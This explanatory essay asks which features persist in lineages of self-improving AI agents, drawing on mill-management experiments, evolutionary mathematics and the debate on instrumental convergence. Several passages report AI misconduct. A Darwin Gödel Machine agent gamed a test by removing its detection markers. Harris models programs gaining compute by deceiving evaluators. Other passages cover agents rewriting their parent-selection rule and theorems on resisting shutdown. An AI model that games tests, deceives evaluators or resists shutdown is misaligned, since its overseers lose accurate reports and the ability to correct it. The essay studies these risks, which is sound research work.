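The economists randomly picked 11 firms to get extensive free help from an international consulting company and used the other six as a comparison. Consultants first spent a month in 20 of the firms' plants, 14 in the assisted firms and six in the comparison firms, and gave each plant a list of recommendations. They then spent four more months helping the 14 assisted plants carry out the recommendations. The remaining plants got no consulting.

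The consultants promoted 38 standard practices, including recording defects by type, tracking how long yarn had been in storage, holding daily meetings about efficiency, maintaining machines before they broke, and paying bonuses for good performance. Some closely resemble the features that agents have given themselves. A defect log is a kind of memory, and reviewing it to find problems is self-monitoring. Tracking yarn is the nearest thing to budget tracking, although it measures stock in a storeroom, while an agent's budget is the number of attempts it has left.

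Before the experiment, 93% of the assisted plants already recorded defects, but they made little use of the records. Only 29% monitored defects daily or by type, and none had a standard system for analysing the records and acting on them.

The assisted plants raised their adoption of the 38 practices by 38 percentage points within about a year, compared with 12 points for plants that received only the recommendations. J-PAL reports that defects fell by roughly half, output rose by 9.4% and productivity rose by 16.6% in the first year. The economists estimated that profits rose by about $325,000 per plant per year.

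J-PAL attributes the firms' failure to adopt these profitable practices earlier mainly to a lack of information, though it describes this explanation as speculative. Owners had often never heard of the less common practices, and apparently doubted that the common ones would raise profits. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms either, partly because a well-managed family firm could grow only as far as its directors' time allowed. This counts against expecting selection to spread good practices quickly. Inertia only partly explains why the firms hadn't adopted the practices, since an owner who has never heard of a practice isn't resisting it.

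### What the mills had kept by 2017

For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms in 2017. All 17 took part, although one was closing because its owner had died. The assisted plants had used 25% of the practices before the experiment and 60% at the end of it, but by 2017 they used only 46%, having lost 40% of the gain. (According to the abstract of the version published in 2020, plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted.) The comparison plants had risen from 28% to 40% and then fallen to 32%, losing about two-thirds of a much smaller gain.

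This was better than most people involved had expected. People at one leading consulting firm generally believed that such improvements last about three years. Before the visit, the consultants and economists had guessed that the assisted plants would be down to 40%. But every assisted plant had improved by 2011 and then slipped by 2017, so none had entered a cycle of continuous improvement in which good management leads to better management.

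The averages hide large differences between practices. These are some of the practices that plants adopted, with the number of plants that had dropped each one by 2017:

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Monitoring defects every day | 16 | 6 |
| Analysing defect records and planning action | 14 | 7 |
| Monitoring the reasons for machine downtime every day | 13 | 1 |
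| Analysing downtime and planning action | 15 | 3 |
| Tracking the age of yarn stock | 11 | 0 |
| Checking closing stock at least weekly | 13 | 3 |
| Preventive machine maintenance | 10 | 0 |
| Displaying procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |

Every plant that began recording defects by type was still doing so, but half of those that had begun analysing the records and planning action had stopped, so recording was evidently easier to sustain than analysis. Most plants did keep analysing downtime, perhaps because a stopped loom costs money immediately and everyone can see it. Plants were most likely to abandon written wall displays and practices that needed a manager's attention every day.

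Bloom and colleagues also asked managers and directors why they had dropped practices. In the assisted plants, they attributed about 59% of cases to a new plant manager, 23% to directors having less time for the plant, and only 17% to the firm deciding that the practice wasn't worthwhile. If these answers are right, most of the losses had little to do with whether the practice worked. But these are people's own explanations, and a new manager may have dropped a practice because it seemed useless.

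Practices that were already common before the experiment were more likely to last. This fits inertia, since people take common practices for granted. Bloom and colleagues emphasise beliefs instead, and a manager may trust a practice because many other mills use it. They also suggest that practices support one another. For example, a mill cannot calculate how much yarn to keep in stock until it records every delivery and checks its stock regularly. This mutual support could explain why the small gains in the comparison plants eroded faster than the large gains in the assisted ones, but with so few plants the difference could be due to chance.

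Practices spread readily inside firms. By 2017, plants in the assisted firms that had never received consulting used 47% of the practices, slightly more than the plants where the consultants had worked. Directors had copied the practices from one plant to another, and a director who owns both plants can use one as a template for the other. Almost nothing spread from the assisted firms to the comparison firms, which picked up a few practices from mills outside the experiment but reported learning none from an assisted firm. The American Economic Association's *Keeping up best practices* (2020) notes that economists still don't fully understand why companies fail to adopt such practices on their own.

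Estimated performance rose even as the plants were dropping practices. By 2017, looms per employee at the assisted firms had increased by about 51% since before the experiment, relative to the comparison firms. Bloom and colleagues estimate from this that labour productivity was 35% higher, but this figure is much rougher than the original measurement because they could not afford to collect full production data. They suggest that the abandoned practices may have been harmful, or that workers went on learning from the changes that remained.

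The experiment is a better test of which practices last than of whether change makes firms more likely to fail. Most of the 38 practices were peripheral in Hannan and Freeman's sense, no firm changed its goals or who was in charge, and 17 firms are too few to detect a modest rise in the failure rate.

### What inertia predicts for agents

In an agent, a core feature is one that much of the other code depends on. Suppose each part of the code that reads the memory file has a 5% chance of breaking when a later version changes the file's format. The change breaks nothing 90% of the time if two parts read the file, but only 36% of the time if twenty do. Because the Darwin Gödel Machine discards broken children, many attempts to replace a heavily used feature would never enter the archive.

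When an agent adds a feature early, there is more time for other code to become dependent on it. The theory therefore implies that early features that much other code depends on will persist even when they no longer help. Two runs could end up with different memory systems only because their first working versions were different.

The competency trap is another reason to expect agents to keep what they have. Over many rounds, an agent's prompts and tools come to fit its existing memory format, much as a firm becomes skilled at its usual procedure. A new format might be better after five rounds of adjustment, but the system tests a child agent immediately after it switches. The Hyperagents system's random selection of parents would still give such a child a reasonable chance of being chosen, as it does for a version that has just used an edit to build a memory.

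Inertia is probably weaker in agents than in firms. A firm that botches a reorganisation may go bankrupt, but an agent that botches an edit produces one bad child and stays in the archive, so it can try again. With a 36% chance of success per attempt, it would need about three attempts on average to succeed. A language model may also be able to rewrite all twenty parts in one edit, at least in a small program. However, researchers have reported inertia in simulated firms run by language models, so it may persist even without employees who have positions to defend.

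Of the three features, memory is the most likely to become core, because planning, diagnosis and score tracking can all read from the same file. Judging by the mills, agents will probably keep writing records more faithfully than they use them. Self-monitoring code that runs automatically should last better than a review the meta agent must choose to do each round, since the mills tended to drop practices that needed daily attention. Such a review could also disappear when a child rewrites the meta agent's instructions, as practices did when a mill got a new manager. Budget tracking is often just a few lines of advice about what to do with the remaining rounds, and little other code depends on it, so inertia hardly protects it.

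A researcher could test whether inertia is keeping a feature in place by deleting it from a late version, repairing the code that called it, and running the benchmark again. If the score does not fall, and most descendants still keep the feature, its current usefulness does not explain why it has lasted. The researcher could then check whether features with more dependent code last longer than equally useful features with less.

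## Mathematical models of which traits last in lineages of self-designing programs

A feature can become more common among agents because agents that have it leave more children, or because agents add it to children that would otherwise lack it. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology, separates these two effects.

### The Price equation

To compare one generation of agents with the next, let x be the share of agents of a certain type, f the average number of children per agent of that type, and f̄ the average number of children per agent overall. Let z be 1 for types with a memory system and 0 for types without one, so the average of z across all agents is the share with memory.

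If every child were an exact copy of its parent, each type's share would change from x to x × f/f̄. The average of z would then change by the covariance of f/f̄ and z, which is positive when agents with memory have more children than the rest. But children differ from their parents. Let z′ be the average of z among the children of a type. The remaining change is the sum of z′ − z over all types, with each type counted in proportion to its children:

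change in the average of z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ x × (f/f̄) × (z′ − z)

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) distinguishes a selection term from a mutation term. For agents that write their own successors, the mutation term measures redesign.

Suppose that 40 of 100 agents have a memory system and that the 100 agents have 120 children in total. Here are two ways the next generation could turn out:

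| | Memory helps | Memory makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Children per agent with memory | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Children per agent without memory | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Children of agents with memory | 60, of which 6 lose it | 48, of which 0 lose it |
| Children of agents without memory | 60, of which 3 gain it | 72, of which 9 gain it |
| Children with memory | 57 (47.5%) | 57 (47.5%) |
| Change due to selection | +10 points | 0 |
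| Change due to redesign | −2.5 points | +7.5 points |

Memory rises from 40% to 47.5% in both cases. In the first, selection favours memory, but the agents' own edits tend to reduce it. In the second, selection has no effect.

A useless feature can end up in most agents. Without selection, if 5% of the children of agents that lack a feature gain it, and 1% of the children of agents that have it lose it, the share of agents with it settles at 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%.

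Anyone with a run's code and family tree can calculate both terms, as long as they compare parents with new children and leave out old versions kept in the archive. But a positive selection term doesn't show that memory caused the extra children. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning, which makes a language model's rewarded answers more likely. In an artificial example, they rewarded only the quality of an answer. A second, unrewarded trait spread when they gave it to good answers more often than bad ones, and declined when they gave it to bad answers more often.

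Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. The equation closely tracked changes in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Their training changed the model's weights, but a feature of an agent's code can hitchhike in the same way.

### Programs on a tree

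The Price equation describes one generation at a time. To describe what happens over many generations, Harris needed a model of how programs produce their successors. Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas a program can write a successor that has little in common with it. The model therefore represents programs as nodes on an infinite tree. Branches lead from each program to its possible successors, and each branch is assigned the probability that the program will propose that successor. The population moves one step along the tree in each generation and never returns to an earlier program.

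A program's code determines what it designs, but people decide how much computing power its successors get, and Harris defines fitness as that amount. People could base the amount on a benchmark or on their own judgement.

A trait is any yes-or-no property of a program. Harris defines four things that can happen to it in the long run:

- It takes over if its share of the population approaches 100%.
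- It dies out if its share approaches zero.
- It survives if it keeps regaining a substantial share, even if it nearly disappears in between.
- It prospers if its share eventually stays above some fixed minimum.

A trait that kept falling to almost 0% of agents and recovering to 30% would survive without prospering. Someone who counted agents at a low point would probably conclude that the trait was dying out.

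### Why descendants matter more than a version's own score

To predict these outcomes, Harris uses the lineage exponent, which is the average factor by which a program's lineage grows per generation in the long run:

lineage exponent = limit of (size of the lineage after s generations)^(1/s), as s increases

This limit equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness in each generation. The program's own fitness is only the first of infinitely many terms, so it doesn't affect the limit unless it is zero.

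Suppose version A has a fitness of 2, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Version B used its edit to add a memory system and has a fitness of 1, but its descendants have a fitness of 1.1. After one generation, A's lineage is twice the size of B's. B's lineage is larger from the ninth generation on, and after 50 generations A's makes up under 2% of the combined total. Experiments on coding agents have also found that a version's score can be a poor predictor of its descendants' performance.

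A descendant can never have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. It can have a lower one, because the exponent measures the best that any branch can achieve, and the descendant may not be on that branch. In one of Harris's examples, the first program has a fitness of 1, and each successor's fitness is higher or lower than its parent's by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. The first program's exponent is 2. A lineage that goes down at the first step can never get above 1. One that first goes down at the third step can approach 1.75, but it also dies out eventually, because only the branch that always goes up keeps an exponent of 2.

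Biologists call a related effect survival of the flattest. A genotype with high fitness can lose to a less fit one if small mutations ruin its offspring, and Harris notes that experiments with viruses have confirmed this. Similarly, a high-scoring agent with fragile code might lose to a lower-scoring agent whose code is easier to edit.

### How quickly one trait displaces another

Divide the population into programs that have a trait and programs that don't. Harris proves that if one group's long-run growth factor is reliably higher than the other's, the faster group takes over. If the two groups start at equal size and grow by constant factors a and b, with b the larger, then after t generations:

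share of the slower group = 1 / (1 + (b/a)^t)

In the general case, where growth can fluctuate, this is an upper limit that holds once t is large enough. Here is the slower group's share when its own growth factor is 1.00:

| Generations | Faster group grows by 1.02 | Faster group grows by 1.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.1% | 27.8% |
| 25 | 37.9% | 8.4% |
| 50 | 27.1% | 0.8% |

An 80-round run could reach fifty generations only if its agents formed nearly a single chain, which would leave few other lineages to displace. Selection therefore has little time to act on small advantages in experiments of this length.

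The calculation also assumes that neither group gains members from the other. This is true of a lineage, which a program can join only by descent, but Harris points out that it need not be true of other traits. A program without a memory system can design a successor that has one, so the group with memory gains a member from outside. Harris calls this the immigration term, which for self-improving agents represents the reinvention of a trait.

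Reinvention can keep a trait common even when selection works against it. In the 1.10 column, suppose memory is the slower trait, agents with memory always pass it on, and 5% of other agents' children acquire it. Memory then settles at 55% of the population instead of falling towards zero. If only 1% of those children acquire it, it settles at about 11%. Finding memory in half of all late agents would therefore not show that it helps them reproduce.

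### Why fitness need not rise

If we substitute fitness for z in the Price equation, the selection term becomes the variance of fitness divided by its average. This cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls when children are exact copies. Biologists call this Fisher's fundamental theorem. In the first case of the earlier table, the average would rise from 1.2 to 1.25 children if no agent's children gained or lost memory.

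Agents that redesign their children are far from this case. Harris gives the counterexample of a tree with a single branch, where each program has only one possible successor, which is less fit than its parent. Fitness falls towards zero, and selection can't prevent it because there are no alternatives to select. A real agent would not usually aim for worse children, but it may misjudge an edit, and a temporary drop in fitness may be necessary for a later improvement.

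If every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself, long-run growth has a floor, but a low one. With a 10% chance and a maximum possible fitness of 2, the floor is only 0.2, and average fitness can keep rising and falling.

A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, does make fitness converge on its maximum. It requires every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If η is 10% and the maximum fitness is 2, the unlocked programs together multiply by at most 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 per generation, because at least a tenth of their successors are locked. Once a program with a fitness of 1.95 appears, some of its successors are locked copies that multiply by 1.95 per generation and so outgrow the unlocked programs. The same happens whenever a fitter program appears.

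The proof requires fitness to have an upper limit. Without one, a new program can be so fit that its successors far outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those successors may be failures. With η at 10%, nearly 90% of the population could have zero fitness at any given time while average fitness rises without limit. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, and the Hyperagents system caps the weights it uses to select parents at random, so bounded fitness is a reasonable assumption for current experiments.

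When programs can lock their designs, nearly all of them end up as locked copies, which never redesign anything. These copies would still contain the code for meta-capabilities such as memory and self-monitoring, inherited from the version they came from, but they would no longer use it to improve themselves. An archive is a better way to keep good versions because it stores them unchanged while their children continue to vary.

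### When deception raises fitness

Harris also models the case where people allocate computing partly on impressions that a program can manipulate. Fitness is then the sum of a contribution from capability and a contribution from deceiving evaluators, and programs pass on the two independently. With locking and bounded fitness, both contributions approach their maximums. If capability can contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 3, fitness approaches 13, and honest programs, limited to 10, would be outcompeted.

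This follows quite directly from the model's assumptions, which include no penalty for deception. A real evaluator who caught a program cheating might cut off its computing. Harris concludes that automated tests may be safer than human judgement because they remove the reward for deceiving people. Programs could still be rewarded for exploiting flaws in the tests.

The same mathematics would apply to any feature that adds to fitness independently of all other features. Memory's effect on fitness is probably not independent, since planning and diagnosis may both depend on memory.

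### What the tree leaves out

In Harris's model, programs do not communicate, merge their code or reuse parts of other systems, and they do not change how they design successors in response to the rest of the population. Because this rules out copying between lineages, the model's tree can't represent a meta agent that reads the whole archive. In real runs, copying would add to the immigration term and could make a feature spread much faster than reinvention alone would.

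*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) adds some of the missing interaction by modelling lineages that compete for shared resources and choose how many copies of themselves to run. Average fitness tends to rise in that model too, if the lineages affect one another weakly enough.

Harris also treats the population as a continuous quantity, which leaves out luck, and luck matters a great deal in a small archive. Suppose an agent acquires a feature that gives it and its descendants an average of 1.1 children each, with the usual random (Poisson) variation, and that each agent can reproduce only once. The lineage then has about an 82% chance of dying out, although it grows on average. An archive makes this less likely because the same agent can become a parent again many rounds later.

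### Adaptation with and without search

In his model, Harris takes the way programs produce successors as given. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare three ways a population can adapt: selection alone, selection plus learning that parents pass on, and both plus a deliberate search for better behaviour.

Their individuals bet on which of two conditions will come next, and only those who bet correctly reproduce. If the first condition occurs 60% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage in the long run is one in which 60% of individuals bet on it. A lineage in which everyone made the same bet would die out the first time the bet was wrong. Lo and Zhao measure poor adaptation by the growth a lineage loses:

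growth regret = p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Here p is the probability of the first condition and f is the share of individuals who bet on it. With p at 0.6 and f at 0.4, growth regret is 0.081, or roughly 8% less growth per generation.

In their main example, p suddenly changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already bets in the new proportions, and the rest still bet in the old ones. These are the average numbers of generations it takes to cut growth regret to 1% of its initial level:

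| How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, plus search with one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, plus search with five variants | 4.1 |
| The same, plus search with ten variants | 3.9 |

Selection is slow because the well-adapted lineage starts out rare. Making it ten times rarer would add about 28 generations, and if no lineage had the right behaviour at the start, selection could never introduce it. Learning avoids this delay because the poorly adapted lineage improves too, closing 10% of the gap in each generation. If it closed much less than 8%, selection alone would be faster in the long run. Search produces variants that each close a random part of the gap, up to half, and keeps the best. Because of that limit, the tenth variant helps much less than the first.

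A self-improving agent can pass what it has learned to its children through a memory file, and self-monitoring could help it decide which variant to keep. The model suggests that both could be very valuable, but Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves in the right direction, which is optimistic for edits to code.

They also work out how many variants an agent should try when each one uses resources. If a variant uses 5% as many resources as a round of learning, the best number is nine when a single variant can close the whole gap, five when it can close at most half, and three when it can close at most a fifth. An agent that chose the number this way would be weighing its use of resources, which is close to budget tracking. But the best number stays the same in every generation, so the model doesn't explain why an agent in the Hyperagents system planned bold changes early and cautious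 ones late.

### Search towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then introduce an error into the evaluator. Search and learning now move behaviour towards the evaluator's target, while reproduction still depends on actual outcomes. The agent improves exactly as fast as before by the evaluator's measure, but it settles on the wrong behaviour, and producing more variants only gets it there sooner.

Selection can eventually correct the mistake, because the lineage with the right behaviour still grows faster, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the right proportion is 60% and the evaluator's target is 55%. The agent gets close to 55% within a few generations. A lineage at 60% then grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. If it started as one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population.

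Most agent experiments lack even this slow correction, since the same benchmark guides the edits and determines which agents have children. Lo and Zhao cite an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was supposed to stop inventing tool results but got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect them. A self-monitoring tool with the wrong measure could similarly lead an agent to raise its score without fixing the problem, and the tool would spread if the benchmark had the same flaw.

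The model leaves out mutation. It also holds constant how well agents learn, how far each variant can reach, how many variants they produce and how the evaluator judges them. An agent in the model therefore never acquires a meta-capability. Lo and Zhao show how much faster a population adapts if it already has inherited learning and search, but not whether agents would develop or keep them.

### Who controls reproduction

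In all these models, the traits that spread depend on what determines fitness. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated selection, where people control which AI systems reproduce, from blind selection, where nobody does. Both count as natural selection in the usual sense, but they can favour opposite traits. Wild animals mostly evolve to look after themselves, whereas breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient.

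Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued that natural selection would make AI systems selfish and power-seeking. Boudry and Friederich reply that this conclusion requires blind selection, and that people still decide which systems to develop and release. They add that domesticated systems would not necessarily be safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. They also argue that systems that escaped human control would not necessarily face blind selection, because an intelligent system might plan its own successors.

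One objection is that a system could work out what people are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with selfish aims to hide must already be selfish, so the objection doesn't explain how selection produced the selfishness. This is a fair point about origins, but Harris's result is harder to dismiss. Deception can increase under human control if evaluators unknowingly reward it, even if no program started with a hidden aim.

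As Boudry explains in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between breeder scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and ecosystem scenarios, where selection arises without people directing it. They are less reassured by human control. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they argue that breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

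Current experiments on self-improving agents are domesticated, so a feature that spreads in them might not spread among agents that competed for computing resources on their own. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell the two settings apart. The side experiment in *Hyperagents* shows why drawing that distinction could be difficult, because the agents rewrote the rule for choosing parents while the researchers still set the tasks.

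## Instrumental convergence: features useful for almost any goal

Harris's mathematics applies to any feature that raises fitness, so we can't use it to predict which features will do so. People who believe in instrumental convergence have listed the means they expect capable agents to pursue, whatever their final goals.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's list

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, applied this idea to self-improving systems. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists tendencies he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless something explicitly counteracted them. Such systems would model and improve their own operation, clarify their goals and protect them from change, protect themselves from harm, acquire resources, and use those resources efficiently. In a talk he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The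 robot can't win games once it is unplugged, so even if chess is its only goal, it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it.

Omohundro also argued, in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), that systems with very different designs would become more alike as they improved themselves, because each would have a reason to remove habits that waste its resources. Suppose an agent prefers memory format B to A, C to B, and A to C. It could switch formats every round and keep returning to the one it started with. According to Omohundro, evolution removes such faults only in situations that come up, whereas a self-improving system could look for them in advance.

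He had in mind a more capable system than today's agents. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he described a self-improving system as one that has formal models of its own program and hardware, learns by watching itself run, and can change every part of itself. Agents that rewrite their harness and then run a benchmark discover many of their faults by failing a test, so they are closer to evolution in his comparison.

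The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discussed five categories. The table compares them with the drives in Omohundro's summit talk and with the three features seen in self-improving agents:

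| Bostrom's category | Omohundro's closest drive | Which of the three features fit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-preservation | None |
| Keeping final goals unchanged | Self-preservation | None |
| Better cognition | Efficiency | Memory, self-monitoring |
| Better technology | Efficiency | Budget tracking |
| More resources | Acquisition | None |

Budget tracking fits better under Bostrom's "better technology", which includes any more efficient way of turning given inputs into results, than under resource acquisition. An agent that plans around its last five rounds is only making better use of what it already has. It would be acquiring resources if it tried to get a sixth round.

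All three features therefore belong to the milder part of the list. If nearly every agent developed them, this would support the claims about cognition and efficiency, but we would learn little about whether agents protect themselves, guard their goals or gather resources.

### How much memory is worth having

Omohundro and Bostrom both think there is a limit to how much memory and self-knowledge an agent should have. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro treats the choice of what to remember as a question of efficiency. His general rule is that an agent should divide a resource among its uses so that a little more would help each use equally. If another minute spent reading notes would add 0.3 points to an agent's score, and another minute testing edits would add 0.5, the agent should read less and test more. By the same rule, it should compress or delete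 memories that are unlikely to improve a future decision. The rule also limits self-monitoring, because at some point acting is worth more than further thought about how to act.

Bostrom similarly argues that information has value only if it could change a decision. Suppose an agent has one edit left. Edit A reliably adds 2 points to its score. Edit B adds 6 points one time in four and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.5, so the agent should choose A. If its notes showed whether B would work, it could choose B when B works and A otherwise, for an average of 3 points. The notes are therefore worth 1 point, and the agent should not read them if doing so would lower its score by more than that. They would be worth nothing if B could never add more than 2 points.

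Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for its own knowledge. He mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. Similarly, a self-improving agent that already receives its old test results has less to gain from building a memory than one that starts each round with nothing.

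He also gives a reason to expect self-monitoring even in agents with very modest goals. An agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could count them again afterward to be more certain it had succeeded. Each check is less useful than the one before, but if checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it would go on checking forever.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

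Omohundro and Bostrom made their case informally. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved a version of part of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). They used a Markov decision process, a standard model with a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

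Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to end state A, or right, where it can choose between end states B and C. Its reward depends only on where it ends up, and the reward for each end state is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Ties therefore have zero probability, and each of the three end states is equally likely to be the best. Going right is optimal unless A is the best, so it is optimal with probability 2/3. If going right offered nine end states, that probability would be 9/10.

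The theorem doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Take any three different rewards, such as 10, 4 and 1. There are six ways to assign them to A, B and C, and four of the six put the 10 on the right. Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by counting in this way. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then at least as many of these reassignments favour the action with more options. (For this result, the agent must have no other way of reaching the states in question.)

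"Most" here refers to a count of possible reward functions, not to the goals people give agents. For example, if a designer assigns the 10 to A, going left is always optimal for that agent.

Turner and colleagues also define power, as the average amount of future reward an agent could get from a state:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total reward from the state − reward for the state itself)

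The formula averages over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The formula leaves out the current state's reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards averages 2/3.

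The best-known application is to shutdown. Many models represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If staying on gives the agent more options, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions.

Real agents are not optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result to retargetable decision procedures. These have a setting, such as a reward function, that someone can change to make them pursue different outcomes. Suppose two of three end states are on the right, and an agent picks the best end state 70% of the time, the second best 20% and the worst 10%. Averaged across the six ways of assigning the rewards, it still goes right two-thirds of the time. An agent that always picks the worst end state does the same. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes each action makes available,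 and doesn't depend on the agent reasoning well.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking in trained systems only to the extent that they optimise the reward function they were trained on.

### Objections to counting goals

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that we can learn little about what a particular agent will do by counting how many reassignments of its rewards would favour an action. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would produce a robber, but this doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the possible actions, most reassignments favour a crime, yet the person is no more dangerous than before. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an agent that learned its values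 from reasonably good training.

He also argues that the count depends too much on how we describe the options. His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can only count sheep in various ways. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would give designers an easy way to make agents harmless. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same, but that would mean the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour, including in the original argument about shutdown.

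This second objection also applies to memory. A notes file with a thousand possible contents gives an agent a thousand new states, but they make no difference if the agent's score is the same in all of them. To show that memory is useful, one has to show that it improves results.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad replied that their theorems mainly support a different claim, that an agent already pursuing something harmful would resist shutdown.

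Another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, questions whether we can derive power-seeking from almost no assumptions about an agent's goals. He accepts that some means are convergent, and finds that agents may tend to keep their options open. But he argues that taking power from humans might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also warns that the claim that power is useful becomes trivial if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up.

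### What survives the objections

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about its goals except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An agent in a given position can choose from a range of lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney compares positions by how wide this range is, and proves how often an agent with random goals would choose the more powerful one:

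| One position gives more power than another if it offers | How often the agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| The same lotteries and some extra ones | More than half the time |
| A range that extends beyond the other's in every direction | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some extra ones | At least half the time |
| A range that extends beyond a relabelled copy of the other's in every direction | More than half the time |

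Tarsney admits the first two results are simple, but argues that they are still informative. An agent might accept some loss or risk to get into a more powerful position. The results also cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, with much the same outcome as if it had been destroyed, so survival rarely reduces its options. An agent that receives free information can ignore it, a point closely related to a theorem by I. J. Good.

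A memory file fits this argument well, since a later version of the agent can always choose not to read it. But if an agent uses one of its last three edits to build a memory, it gives up whatever else it could have done with that edit, so having the memory and still having the edit each offer options that the other doesn't.

Tarsney proves that this problem is general, since no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose an agent is choosing between two positions, and there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second position, it can make any one outcome 50% likely, leaving the others with a one in six chance each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth prefers the first position, which lets it guarantee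 an outcome it likes. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 50% chance of getting that outcome instead of 33%.

Self-improving agents could differ in the same way. An agent that does well as long as it avoids breaking its code might benefit most from adding a log of failed edits, while one that needs a rare breakthrough might do better to use the same edit to add a tool for trying bold changes.

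Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power makes almost any goal easier to achieve. An agent with 80 rounds and a fixed benchmark is far from that position. It mostly faces trade-offs, and the general argument does little to predict how it will resolve them.

He leaves open how often seeking power means taking it from others. As he uses the word, an agent can gain power without anyone else losing any, for example by keeping a memory file.

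### From useful to adopted

Nathaniel Sharadin, also a philosopher, asks what it means for an action to be useful. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he reconstructs Bostrom's argument as follows. An agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. Therefore almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

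Sharadin accepts the premise about reasons but disputes the one about resources. He argues that the resource premise depends on what "promotes" means, and that neither of the main accounts, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal, supports it. One possible reply is that Tarsney's results concern which option an agent would choose, so they do not use the concept of promotion. The dispute also matters less for self-improving agents, because researchers can remove a feature and measure whether the score falls.

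Thorstad accepts that a means can be useful for many goals but denies that agents will therefore pursue it. He points out that Bostrom's thesis does not separate these two claims. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

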